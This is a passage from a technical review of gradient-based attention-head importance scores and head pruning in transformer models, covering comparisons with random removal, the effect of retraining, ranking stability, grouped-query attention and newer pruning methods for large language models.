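The importance score's lead over random removal grows from 0.7 points with 10% of heads removed to 9.7 points with 50% removed. It leads on seven of the eight tasks at each level, and the exception is SST-2 at 10% and 30% and CoLA at 50%. The small gap at 10% makes sense, because if removing most heads one at a time does little harm to a model's performance, removing any 14 together will usually do little harm too. Even when heads are pruned by score, removing half of them leaves the model 7.3 points worse than the intact one.

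Held and Yang found a similar advantage in their multilingual test. Removing heads at random significantly lowered accuracy in at least 12 of the 15 languages, while removing them by importance score did so only in Greek.

But they also found a case where removing heads at random worked better than using the importance ranking. They fine-tuned the same kind of model to label parts of speech in English, then tested it in other languages. In Chinese, its accuracy was only 50.2%. Removing 18 heads at random raised this to 55.3%, while removing the 18 lowest-scoring heads lowered it to 48.9%. Removing the 18 heads with negative Shapley values raised it to 62.6%. This is probably because many heads hurt the model in Chinese. Heads with large effects get high importance scores even when those effects are harmful, so the ranking keeps them, while random removal takes out some of them.

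A single random draw can also give an unrepresentative baseline. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated its random removals with eight further draws on each of several language models with about a billion weights. In OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, so a single draw was representative. In Pythia 1B, where random removal had a large and unexpected effect, the result depended mostly on the draw. The paper recommends at least five draws in such cases.

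Its random sets also have the same number of heads in each layer as the set they are compared with. This would be a useful control for the importance score, since a score could beat uniform random removal by sparing the right layers, even if it ranked the heads within each layer no better than chance.

### Retraining removes most of the advantage

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested the score before and after retraining. They fine-tuned BERT five times on each of the nine GLUE tasks, each time with a different random starting point for the small classifier on top of the pre-trained model. They put a gate on each layer's feed-forward block so they could score it the same way as a head. In each round they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one feed-forward block. When removing both would have pushed performance below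 90% of the full model's, they removed only heads and then only feed-forward blocks, up to the same limit.

Prasanna and colleagues compared three kinds of subnetwork of the same size. The "good" ones contain the parts that survived pruning, and the random ones contain parts drawn at random from the full model. The "bad" ones contain the parts that pruning removed, plus enough randomly chosen surviving parts to reach the same size. To retrain a subnetwork, the researchers reset its parts to their pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them again.

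The averages below leave out WNLI, a task that BERT fails to learn. Scores run up to 1, and the full model averages 0.82.

| Subnetwork | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Good (chosen by score) | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The chosen subnetworks lead by 0.15 before retraining but by only about 0.03 afterwards. On MultiNLI, for example, the scores were 0.76 and 0.64 after pruning, and 0.80 and 0.79 after retraining.

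Before retraining, the MultiNLI accuracy of random subnetworks had a standard deviation of 0.19 across the five runs, so a comparison with a single random subnetwork would have been very weak evidence.

Even the bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks once retrained, about as good as the recurrent networks that researchers used before BERT (0.66 to 0.68). A BERT of the same reduced size with random starting weights reached only 0.52, so the parts with the lowest scores evidently still contain a lot of useful information from pre-training.

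Prasanna and colleagues chose the subnetworks on the same development data that they used to test them. They did this deliberately, to find the best and worst parts for that data, but it gives the good subnetworks an unfair advantage. The 0.15 lead before retraining may therefore be somewhat too large. The near-tie after retraining is more convincing, since it appeared despite the advantage.

Second, most of the subnetworks contain more than half of the model, so a good one and a bad one have to overlap. If both contain 60% of the parts, at least a third of the bad subnetwork also belongs to the good one.

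In another experiment, Prasanna and colleagues avoided the overlap by keeping only the heads and feed-forward blocks that had survived in all five runs, roughly 10% to 30% of the model. They compared these with equally small selections from the rest. The table gives the results after retraining. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, in QQP whether two questions are duplicates, and in STS-B how similar two sentences are. RTE is a small dataset similar to MultiNLI.

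| Task | Always giving the most common answer | Survived in all runs | Random | Least likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| QQP | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| QNLI | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| CoLA | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| STS-B | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| MRPC | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| RTE | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

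Prasanna and colleagues emphasise that the bad and random selections did nearly as well on six of the nine tasks. But the ties on MRPC and RTE are uninformative about the choice of parts, because none of the subnetworks does much better there than always giving the most common answer, and WNLI is no more informative. That leaves three informative ties and three tasks where the choice mattered, two of them by a huge margin. So retraining doesn't always make the ranking irrelevant, at least when little of the model remains. However, these subnetworks also include feed-forward blocks, and the advantage could come from those rather than from the heads.

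### Random pruning followed by long retraining

In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) removed heads from a 144-head translation model at random instead of by rank, then trained the rest for another 30 epochs. With 60% of the heads removed, BLEU fell by at most 0.15 points in English-Russian and English-German. With one random head left in each attention layer, it fell by 1.6 and 1.0 points respectively. Michel and colleagues had concluded that cutting a model this far would require retraining or cause a substantial loss, so the retraining presumably accounts for most of the preserved performance.

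Removing half of BERT's heads at random and then fine-tuning for 10 epochs lowered average accuracy on four GLUE tasks by less than a point. With 90% of the heads removed, MultiNLI accuracy was still 75.1%, down from 83.7%.

Despite the title, Budhraja and colleagues did not test the gradient-based score. "Importance" in their paper mostly means a head's location. Voita and colleagues' work had suggested that the important heads of a translation model are in the lower self-attention layers and the upper encoder-decoder layers. Budhraja and colleagues compared keeping more heads in those places with doing the exact opposite:

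| Heads removed | BLEU, keeping the "important" locations | BLEU, removing them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Neither choice is consistently better. Location mattered somewhat in BERT, where removing all the heads in the middle layers was worse than removing all the heads in an equal number of top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons.

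This is good evidence that the location of the heads hardly matters in a translation model that will be retrained anyway. It doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues, who never retrained. With enough retraining, many different sets of heads can learn the task, but without it the remaining heads can't adapt to the removal, so the choice of which heads to remove matters a great deal. The ranking is therefore most useful to someone who wants to use the pruned model as it is or can retrain it only very little.

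### Different heads survive in different runs

Prasanna and colleagues also checked whether the same heads survive across five fine-tuning runs on each task. The runs share the same pre-trained weights, so this is a fairly easy test, but agreement was low. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task.

About half of the heads survived this pruning, so two runs would agree by chance on whether to prune a head about 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.15 corresponds to agreement on 57.5% of the heads and a kappa of 0.32 to 66%.

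*When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Rogers's article on the study in The Gradient, adds that a few heads survived in every run and some in none. For about 70% of the heads, the outcome had a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.55, which fits heads that survived in some of the five runs but not in others. If survival were a coin toss each time, about 94% of the heads would fall in that range, so the ranking is unstable but not random.

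Prasanna and colleagues attribute the instability to the distribution of the scores. In any round of pruning, most heads have low scores that are close together, so small differences between runs are enough to reorder them. Suppose two heads have typical scores of 0.10 and 0.11, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs. Their order will then reverse in about 36% of runs. A head with a typical score of 0.50 would almost never fall below either.

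This also explains how an unstable ranking can beat random removal by so much. Removing half the heads at random also removes about half of the few high-scoring ones. The score's advantage may come mostly from keeping those heads, even if it orders the rest almost arbitrarily. One could test this by keeping the top of the ranking fixed and shuffling everything below it. If the pruned model did just as well, the lower part of the ranking would contain no useful information.

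Low agreement between runs may have causes other than a flawed score. Rogers gives two possible explanations. Either most of BERT's parts are redundant, so that most random subsets contain the same information, or the parts differ and the score isn't sensitive enough to detect it. Saturation would be one reason for this insensitivity. A third possibility is that separately fine-tuned models rely on different heads, in which case even a perfect score ought to give different rankings. A useful test would be to prune one run's model using another run's ranking. If this worked as well as using the model's own ranking, the disagreements would be harmless.

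Results were much more stable between runs when Prasanna and colleagues pruned the same models by removing the individual weights with the smallest absolute values. The share of weights that survived in each head or block hardly changed. But this method depends mainly on the size of the pre-trained weights, which were the same in every run, so its stability isn't evidence that it measures importance better.

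*Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) found that gradient-based head scores also vary with the random seed and the learning rate in BART-large, which, unlike BERT, is an encoder-decoder model. Some heads had consistently high or low scores within their layer, as in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments.

Rankings are difficult to compare when pre-training is repeated as well, because the heads in a layer start out interchangeable, so head 5 in one model may have the same function as head 9 in another. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared GPT-like models trained from different seeds and found that heads in the middle layers were the least stable, especially in deeper models. Training with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made heads considerably more stable. The study doesn't test the gradient-based score, but it suggests that a ranking from one pre-trained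 model can't simply be applied to another by matching head numbers.

### How many examples the score needs

Some instability could come from scoring the heads on too few examples. Choi and colleagues normally used 32 examples, and also tried seven sample sizes from 1 to 1,024. When they used the original score to remove 10% of BERT's heads, sample size hardly mattered, and the standard deviation across sizes was at most 0.4 points on the five tasks measured by accuracy. When they removed 50%, it rose to 2.3 points on SST-2 and 3.0 on QNLI.

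These results measure the pruned model's accuracy, so they don't show that the ranking was stable. When only 10% of the heads are pruned, many different choices of heads give nearly the same accuracy.

If the standard deviation of a head's absolute derivatives across examples is about equal to their mean, a rough calculation gives an error of about 18% when averaging over 32 examples and about 3% over 1,024. Thirty-two examples are enough to distinguish a head from one that is several times as important, but not from one that is 10% more important. Since most heads have similar scores, the extra examples matter mainly for the lower and middle parts of the ranking.

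Chiang and Chen (2021) used far more data in *Why Can You Lay Off Heads?* For their two largest tasks, they scored heads on a random 20% of the training set, almost 79,000 sentence pairs for MultiNLI. However, more data can't remove the differences between separately trained models.

### Other tasks and languages

If rankings carried over between tasks, one could score a model once and prune it for many purposes. Michel and colleagues compared different kinds of text only within the same task, and the agreement they found was mostly among the top-ranked heads.

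Chiang and Chen tested a bigger jump, from pre-training to fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT with 384 heads, and trained five versions for each of four GLUE tasks. They first found the heads that each fine-tuned model needed to keep 90% of its performance, removing the lowest-scoring ones first. Then they pruned the original model by its scores on the pre-training task, predicting hidden words, and measured how many of the heads needed later were still there:

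$$\text{recall} = \frac{|H_{\text{pre}} \cap H_{\text{task}}|}{|H_{\text{task}}|}$$

Here $H_{\text{pre}}$ is the set of heads kept for the pre-training task, and $H_{\text{task}}$ is the set needed for the later task. If the later task needs 100 heads and 92 of them are in $H_{\text{pre}}$, recall is 92%.

When the original model had been pruned to about 75% of its pre-training performance, recall was above 90% for all four tasks. Fewer than half of the heads were left then, so a random selection would have had a recall below 50%. The agreement was much better than Prasanna and colleagues found between runs of a single task. But recall, unlike kappa, doesn't count heads that $H_{\text{pre}}$ keeps unnecessarily as disagreements.

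Chiang and Chen conclude that a smaller general-purpose model should aim to keep at least 75% of the original's pre-training performance. They infer this from the overlap between heads, but the earlier retraining results suggest that a model could also do well with many other sets of heads.

The evidence conflicts on whether similar tasks need similar heads. In *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), Hao and colleagues used their own attribution score, which averages gradients along a path, and found that the importance of heads was strongly correlated between data sets for the same kind of task. Prasanna and colleagues found more overlap between tasks than chance would produce, but it didn't follow the type of task. QQP and MRPC both ask whether two texts mean the same thing, yet they shared no more surviving heads than QQP and MultiNLI did. Each pair shared 52 to 55. Both results could be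 right, because a few very important heads can produce a strong correlation, while the list of survivors depends on many heads near the cut-off.

Two results show how much head importance varies across languages, though neither uses the gradient-based score. *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021) ranked the heads of a translation model by several measures of their attention weights and found similar rankings for different language pairs. Held and Yang's Shapley values also agreed closely across languages, except for Swahili.

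The share of heads that can be pruned safely may change even if the ranking carries over. *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) removed half the heads at random, which lowered the model's performance on English GLUE tasks by only about 2%. Performance fell more on sentence-pair classification across languages, though the drop was smaller for languages with a lot of pre-training data. Testing the pruned model only in English would miss most of the damage.

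### What the surviving heads attend to

A high score would be easier to trust if high-scoring heads did something recognisable. Prasanna and colleagues used a classifier trained on 400 hand-labelled examples to sort the attention patterns of BERT's heads into five types. In the first four, a head attends mostly to neighbouring words, mostly to punctuation and special markers, mostly to both, or evenly across the sentence. The fifth type includes all other patterns and is the only one that could reflect more complicated grammatical relations, so its frequency gives an upper limit on how many heads reflect them.

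The heads that survived in every run were no more likely than other heads to belong to this type. The correlation was 0.015, or 0.025 when the analysis also accounted for the size of the vectors each head adds up.

This seems to contradict Voita and colleagues, whose last surviving heads mostly had recognisable functions, but part of the difference comes from definitions. Voita and colleagues counted attention to a neighbouring word as a function, while Prasanna and colleagues did not count it as linguistic knowledge, and many of their surviving heads had this pattern. Rogers also points out that the two studies used different models and pruning methods.

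Chiang and Chen also looked at how much a head's attention weights change during fine-tuning. The correlation between this change and the importance score was 0.10 or lower on every task. So neither a head's attention pattern nor its change during fine-tuning seems to be a good substitute for the score, and we can't tell what a head does from a high score alone.

### Rival scores and normalisation

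Hao and colleagues compared three ways to rank BERT's heads for pruning: the measured change in accuracy from removing each head, the gradient-based importance score, and their own attribution score. The attribution score did much better than the change in accuracy and about as well as the importance score. Michel and colleagues also found that their score did better than the measured changes. Since the attribution score takes more computation, the simpler importance score is preferable when the two perform about equally.

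Changing the normalisation may be an easier improvement. Chiang and Chen tried three versions of the importance score on RoBERTa: raw scores, scores divided by the layer's $\ell_2$ norm, as Michel and colleagues recommend, and scores divided by the layer's sum (the $\ell_1$ norm). Dividing by the sum preserved the most performance at the same level of pruning. RoBERTa then kept over 90% of its performance on all four tasks after losing more than half of its heads.

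In the earlier example, one layer has scores of 10, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four scores of 1. With the $\ell_2$ norm, the dominant head gets 0.99 and each head in the even layer gets 0.5. With the sum, they get 0.77 and 0.25, so the dominant head scores about three times as high as the heads in the even layer instead of twice as high. The three weak heads beside it also score closer to the heads in the even layer. This may be why the sum works better, but Chiang and Chen don't test the explanation.

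The best score can also depend on the kind of attention. In the multilingual translation study, the better score was a head's largest attention weight for encoder self-attention and its coverage of the source sentence for encoder-decoder attention.

### Adding attention entropy

Choi and colleagues argue that the importance score is incomplete because it ignores where a head attends. The score depends only on the head's output and the gradient at that output. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a single word, and another spreads its weight evenly over ten words that each have the same value vector as that word. The two heads have equal outputs, so their scores are also equal if the gradients match.

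For pruning, this isn't obviously a fault. If two heads in a layer add the same vector on every text, removing either has the same effect, regardless of their attention weights. The weights can still be a clue to something the derivative misses, such as saturation or a head's behaviour on texts unlike those used for scoring. As evidence, Choi and colleagues show a film review that BERT misclassified after pruning. Some of the removed heads had attended strongly to the words that revealed the reviewer's opinion.

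Their remedy uses *attention entropy*, which is $-\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$ for attention weights $\alpha_i$. It is 0 when all the weight is on one token and reaches its maximum when the weight is spread evenly. They rescale both the importance scores and the entropies so that the lowest value in the model becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and combine them:

$$C_h = w\,\hat I_h + (1 - w)(1 - \hat E_h)$$

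Here $\hat I_h$ is the rescaled importance score, $\hat E_h$ is the rescaled entropy, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With $w = 0.5$, a head with an importance of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.55. A head with an importance of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.9 gets 0.35, so it is removed first, although its importance score is three times as high.

Choi and colleagues support this with two bounds. The first is the bound on the increase in loss discussed earlier. Its derivation treats the outputs of one layer's heads as a single long vector, so it doesn't cover heads in different layers, although people normally prune many layers at once. One can write a similar bound for the whole model in terms of the gates:

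$$\text{increase in loss} \;\le\; \sum_{h\ \text{removed}} I_h + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,k$$

Here $k$ is the number of removed heads and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the average loss as all the gates change together. $\kappa$ now includes every interaction between layers, which Choi and colleagues' curvature formula doesn't cover. For the two identical heads in the earlier example, the curvature term would have to be far larger than the sum of the scores.

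The second bound is meant to show that removing heads with concentrated attention widens the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training data and on new data. The derivation seems to contain a mistake. It adds up how much the outputs of the removed heads would change if one training example were different, but the pruned model's predictions depend only on the remaining heads. Applying the same argument to the remaining heads would favour keeping those with widely spread attention, the opposite of what the combined score does. The case for adding entropy therefore depends on the experiments.

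With half of BERT's heads removed, pruning by the combined score gives an average result of 81.4, against 79.5 for the importance score alone. Most of the difference comes from CoLA, where the result rises from 59.5 to 68.5. Choi and colleagues' headline figure, a 15.2% improvement in quality, refers to CoLA alone.

Averages over five random seeds show the same pattern. The combined score was 2.0 points ahead with 50% of the heads removed, and CoLA accounted for more than two thirds of that lead. It was about 0.4 points ahead at 10%, 0.3 points behind at 20%, about 0.5 points ahead at 30%, and level at 40%.

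The combined score also has a setting, $w$, that the original lacks. Choi and colleagues describe tuning $w$ separately for each task and pruning level in one place, and choosing a single value on held-out data and using it throughout in another. The first procedure would give the combined score an advantage. A value of $w$ close to 1 gives nearly the original ranking, so a tuned mixture can hardly do worse than the original on the data used for tuning.

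Choi and colleagues tested a ranking by entropy alone, but as they describe it, this ranking removes the heads with the most concentrated attention first, whereas the combined score is meant to keep them. At 30% removal, it averaged 73.6, which is 6 points worse than random removal. This suggests that concentrated heads are worth keeping on average, but a ranking that removes the most spread-out heads first would be a fairer comparison. It would also take even less computation than the importance score, since entropy needs only the attention weights from the forward pass.

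## Head importance in large language models

Most of the rankings so far come from models that do one task, such as translating or classifying sentence pairs, so it was clear which loss to differentiate. A large language model predicts the next token of any text, and people use the same weights to write code, answer questions and summarise reports. A head's importance score therefore depends on the prompts used to measure it and on which tokens count towards the loss.

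### Removing 70% of the heads in OPT-66B

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, applied the score to OPT-66B, an open language model from Meta with 66 billion weights. They studied *in-context learning*, where a model does a task from a prompt, with or without a few solved examples, and its weights stay the same. OPT-66B has 64 layers with 72 heads each, and these 4,608 heads hold about a third of its weights. Measuring the exact effect of removing each head on 14 tasks was not feasible, so they used the gradient-based score. Exact measurement was feasible for the 64 feed-forward blocks, so they removed those directly.

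Bansal and colleagues computed the loss on the tokens of the correct answer, not on those of the prompt. They ranked the heads separately for each task and for prompts with zero, one and five solved examples. They then removed the lowest-scoring heads in steps of 10%, without retraining. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward blocks together lowered accuracy on prompts without solved examples by 5 percentage points.

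Removing 70% of the heads is a much larger cut than the 40% that Michel and colleagues could remove from BERT on MultiNLI, but the test was lenient. Most of the tasks are multiple choice, so the model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the others. On two tasks, accuracy without solved examples even rose after the 70% were removed, which suggests that the intact model performed poorly on them. The heads were also ranked separately for each task, so the result doesn't show that a single pruned model can still do all 14 tasks. The main experiments don't compare ranked removal with random removal, so it's unclear how much the ranking helped.

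Newer results on ordinary text are less encouraging. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, removed whole heads from several models without retraining and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. For OPT-6.7B, a smaller relative of OPT-66B, their best method gave a perplexity of 18.5 with 12.5% of the heads removed, 27.9 with 25% and 152 with 50%. For Mistral-7B, the best results were 13.3 with 25% removed and 54.1 with 50%. Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026) report in *TriSP* that the intact Mistral-7B has a perplexity of 5.25, though their test set-up was probably not identical.

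The models here are smaller than OPT-66B and the scores are different, so this isn't a replication of the OPT-66B study. But a model with a perplexity of 152 gives the correct next token a typical probability of less than 1%, and it would write very poor text. The 70% figure is best read as a result about one model from 2022 choosing between answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that large models of the time may have been under-trained for in-context learning. If so, newer models might have fewer heads that can be removed without harm.

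### The ranking depends on the prompts

Bansal and colleagues computed rank correlations between the head rankings for different tasks to see whether the tasks need the same heads. Every pair of tasks had a positive correlation with a p-value below 0.01. With 4,608 heads, however, a correlation of about 0.04 is enough to reach that threshold, so even rankings that barely agree can pass it.

Even when the task stays the same, changing only the number of solved examples in the prompt reorders a large part of the head ranking. The average correlation was 0.39 between zero examples and one, 0.37 between zero and five, and 0.41 between one and five.

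Agreement was better among the most important heads. ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, had a correlation of only 0.13 with two common-sense tasks, COPA and Winogrande. Yet ReCoRD shared 71% of its top 30% of heads with COPA and 76% with Winogrande, where chance would give 30%. (These numbers fit together poorly. A 71% overlap would produce a correlation of about 0.37 even if the order inside the top and bottom groups were random.)

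Bansal and colleagues also pruned heads for one task using the importance ranking from another. With up to 50% of the heads removed, this hardly affected accuracy on the three tasks they tried. At 70%, using ReCoRD's ranking caused a sharp drop in accuracy on COPA and Winogrande when the prompts had no solved examples, but the drop disappeared with five examples.

They then averaged the scores over all 14 tasks and tested the resulting ranking on two new ones. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, it performed within 1 to 2 points of the task's own ranking. It did less well on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. The common ranking seems good enough for moderate pruning on similar tasks, but an average over multiple-choice questions may not reliably show which heads the model needs for writing.

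Some of the shared heads may do something quite general. *Induction heads* look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Bansal and colleagues used random sequences of tokens to measure how strongly each head looks for earlier occurrences. Removing the 20% of heads with the lowest importance scores left most of the model's total ability to find earlier occurrences, which declined steeply only after 40% of heads were removed. The ability to copy fell steadily from the start, so even low-ranked heads contribute to it.

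### Heads that share keys and values

Many newer models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. *QK-Wanda* (2026) describes Llama 3.1-8B as having 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, so four query heads share each key-value head. The gate still works because each query head has its own output and its own block of the output projection. But removing one query head saves less, because the other three still use the shared keys and values.

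Mistral-7B has the same arrangement, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 128 dimensions per head. Each of a head's matrices has $4{,}096 \times 128$ entries, or about 0.52 million. Removing a head from Mistral-7B deletes only the query and output matrices, whereas it deletes all four matrices in LLaMA-2-7B, which has the same width but doesn't share keys and values.

| | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
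|---|---|---|
| Query heads / key-value heads per layer | 32 / 32 | 32 / 8 |
| Weights saved by removing one head | 2.10 million | 1.05 million |
| Half the heads removed, none of the groups complete | – | 0.54 billion (7.4% of the model) |
| Half the heads removed, in complete groups | 1.07 billion (15.9%) | 0.67 billion (9.3%) |

Dewage and colleagues likewise report savings of about 8% with grouped queries and 16% without. They set the heads' weights to zero instead of deleting them, so their models didn't become much faster. Kara laouar and colleagues count four matrices for every head when deciding how much to prune. This count is right for LLaMA-2-7B, but it overstates what removing a single query head saves in Mistral-7B, which they also test.

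Another reason to remove complete groups is that it saves memory during text generation, when a model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it can still attend to. At two bytes per number, Mistral-7B needs about 131 kilobytes per token, or 0.54 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens. Removing half the groups halves this memory, but removing half the query heads saves none of it if every group keeps at least one head.

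Scoring a group requires one gate for all four heads. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to this gate is the sum of the four separate derivatives:

$$I_{\text{group}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\sum_{h \in \text{group}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Adding up the heads' existing importance scores gives a different answer from computing the group's derivative. If the heads' derivatives on an example are $+0.2$, $-0.2$, $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, the group's derivative is 0, but the absolute values add up to 0.6.

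Removing whole groups also gives less choice over which heads to prune. Suppose one group has a head with a derivative of $-1$ and three idle heads, and another has four heads with derivatives of $-0.3$. The first group scores 1 and the second scores 1.2, so pruning by group removes the first group, which contains the most important of the eight heads. Pruning single heads would remove the three idle ones first.

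Dewage and colleagues and *EfficientLLM* (2025) remove single query heads and delete the keys and values only once all the heads that use them are gone, whereas *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes each key-value head together with all its query heads. It chooses these groups by measured perplexity instead of a gradient and removes several in each round to save computation.

### LLM-Pruner and its successors

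First-order scores remain common for pruning language models, but usually at the level of weights. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, first find the sets of weights that have to go together, such as a head's four matrices, and estimate how much the loss would change without them. For one matrix $W$ with entries $w_{ij}$, the first-order estimate is

$$I_W = \left|\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ij}}\right|$$

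If $W$ is a head's whole output matrix, the sum inside is exactly the derivative with respect to the head's gate, because scaling the matrix scales the head's output. The same is true of the value matrix in a model like LLaMA-7B, which has no biases and doesn't share value matrices between heads. For the query and key matrices, the sum instead measures how the loss changes if the head's match scores become larger and its attention more concentrated.

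Ma and colleagues also try a finer version that takes the absolute value for each weight before adding up:

$$I_W = \sum_{ij} \left|w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ij}}\right|$$

If two weights contribute $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, the first version gives 0 and the second gives 1. The second no longer estimates the effect of removing the head, because removing a head removes all its weights together and their effects can cancel.

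Yet the second version worked better. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B with 20% of its weights removed, before any retraining. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks.

| Score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 12.6 | 63.3% |
| Absolute value per weight | 19.1 | 56.7% |
| Absolute value per matrix | 22.3 | 53.3% |
| Random | 27.5 | 52.7% |
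| Size of the weights | 582 | 42.7% |

The version closest to the gate derivative therefore hardly beat random removal on accuracy. One likely reason is that the formula uses the combined loss on all examples, so effects of opposite sign cancel. Michel and colleagues took the absolute value for each example to avoid this. The comparison also covers feed-forward neurons, so it isn't a test of head scores alone.

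Ma and colleagues justify using the gradient on the grounds that they don't score the model on its original training data, so the average gradient needn't be zero. But they use only 10 samples of 128 tokens each. With so few, the average would be far from zero by chance, even on the training data. If the derivatives on single samples vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their average over 10 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The score may therefore mostly measure how much a weight's effect varies between texts, much like the original importance score.

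The advantage over random removal survived brief retraining. In LLaMA-13B, pruning by score beat random removal by 4.7 points before retraining and by 4.2 points after. In Prasanna and colleagues' BERT experiments, retraining removed most of the advantage. Ma and colleagues retrained only small added matrices on about 50,000 examples, which may be too little to make up for a poor choice of what to remove.

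For whole heads, the evidence is mixed. Dewage and colleagues compared the per-weight gradient-based score with one that needs no data and favours heads with unusually large weights. In LLaMA-3-8B, the gradient-based score did much better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 41.4 when a quarter of the heads were removed, but in RoBERTa-large it did far worse, with 81.8 against 10.3. One Mistral result also looks odd, because the gradient-based score gave a perplexity of 93.6 with 12.5% of the heads removed but only 13.3 with 25%. All the experiments used one random seed, so small differences between the methods mean little.

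Kara laouar and colleagues combine the per-weight gradient score with a second score that multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their inputs. Removing 30% of the weights from Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, gave a perplexity of 12.2 with the gradient score alone, 11.3 with the second score alone and 11.0 with both. The gradient score was the weaker of the two, but adding it to the second score improved the result slightly. Choi and colleagues similarly found that adding attention entropy to the gate score helped in LLaMA-2-7B.

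The original head score needs the derivatives of only one gate per head, so it avoids the memory needed to store a gradient for every weight, a common objection to these methods. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) uses LLM-Pruner's score to prune language models for autonomous driving during reinforcement learning.

### Masking every head for reasoning problems

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid gradients, arguing that they measure only local sensitivity, are noisy, and depend heavily on the particular input. A head with a large gradient may therefore be safe to remove, and one with a small gradient may still matter. These objections are reasonable. Saturation, for example, can give an important head a small gradient.

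Instead, they close each head's gate and measure the rise in loss on 128 to 256 problems from each of three collections: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions that take several steps (StrategyQA) and school science (ARC-Challenge). They divide the problems into three or five subsets, compute the average loss on each subset with the head masked, and take the median of these averages. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60 on three subsets, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.21. Using the median makes the ranking more stable, but it can also hide a head that matters a great deal for a few problems. Even with exact masking, self-repair can still make a head look less important than it is.

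Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so running the method on 384 problems requires about 393,000 forward passes, roughly 340 times as much computation as the gradient-based score.

Sheth and colleagues don't then remove whole heads, partly because of the shared keys and values. They convert each head's effect $\Delta_h$ into a factor between 1 and 10,

$$F_h = 1 + 9\,\frac{\Delta_h - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}}$$

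and multiply the size of each weight in the head by it. Feed-forward weights get the average factor of the heads in their layer. The weights with the lowest products become zero. One extreme head can make the factors nearly useless for the rest. If the effects range from 0 to 1 and a typical important head has an effect of 0.05, its factor is only 1.45.

The only baseline is Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

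| Weights removed | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| 10% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| | Masking | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| 20% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 |
| | Masking | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 |
| 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 |
| | Masking | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 |

Masking did better in five of the six comparisons at 10% and 20%. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the differences at these levels were at most 1.5 points. But some scores are hard to interpret as measures of reasoning ability. Wanda's GSM8K score is 12.6 points higher with 20% of the weights removed than with 10%. Its ARC-Challenge score is 8.5%, far below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. An answer counts only if its last line has the required format, so many of the failures may be due to formatting.

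Sheth and colleagues don't compare masking with a gradient-based score, so their results don't show that avoiding gradients helps. Computing $F_h$ from the gate derivatives and leaving everything else unchanged would test this directly. The results also provide little evidence about removing heads. In development runs, when they removed whole heads using the same scores, a few wrong choices sharply reduced performance.

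Those runs also support the point about prompts. When they measured the heads' effects on Wikipedia text instead of reasoning problems, perplexity after pruning was similar, but performance on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge tended to be worse. They give no figures for this comparison.

### Turning heads up instead of off

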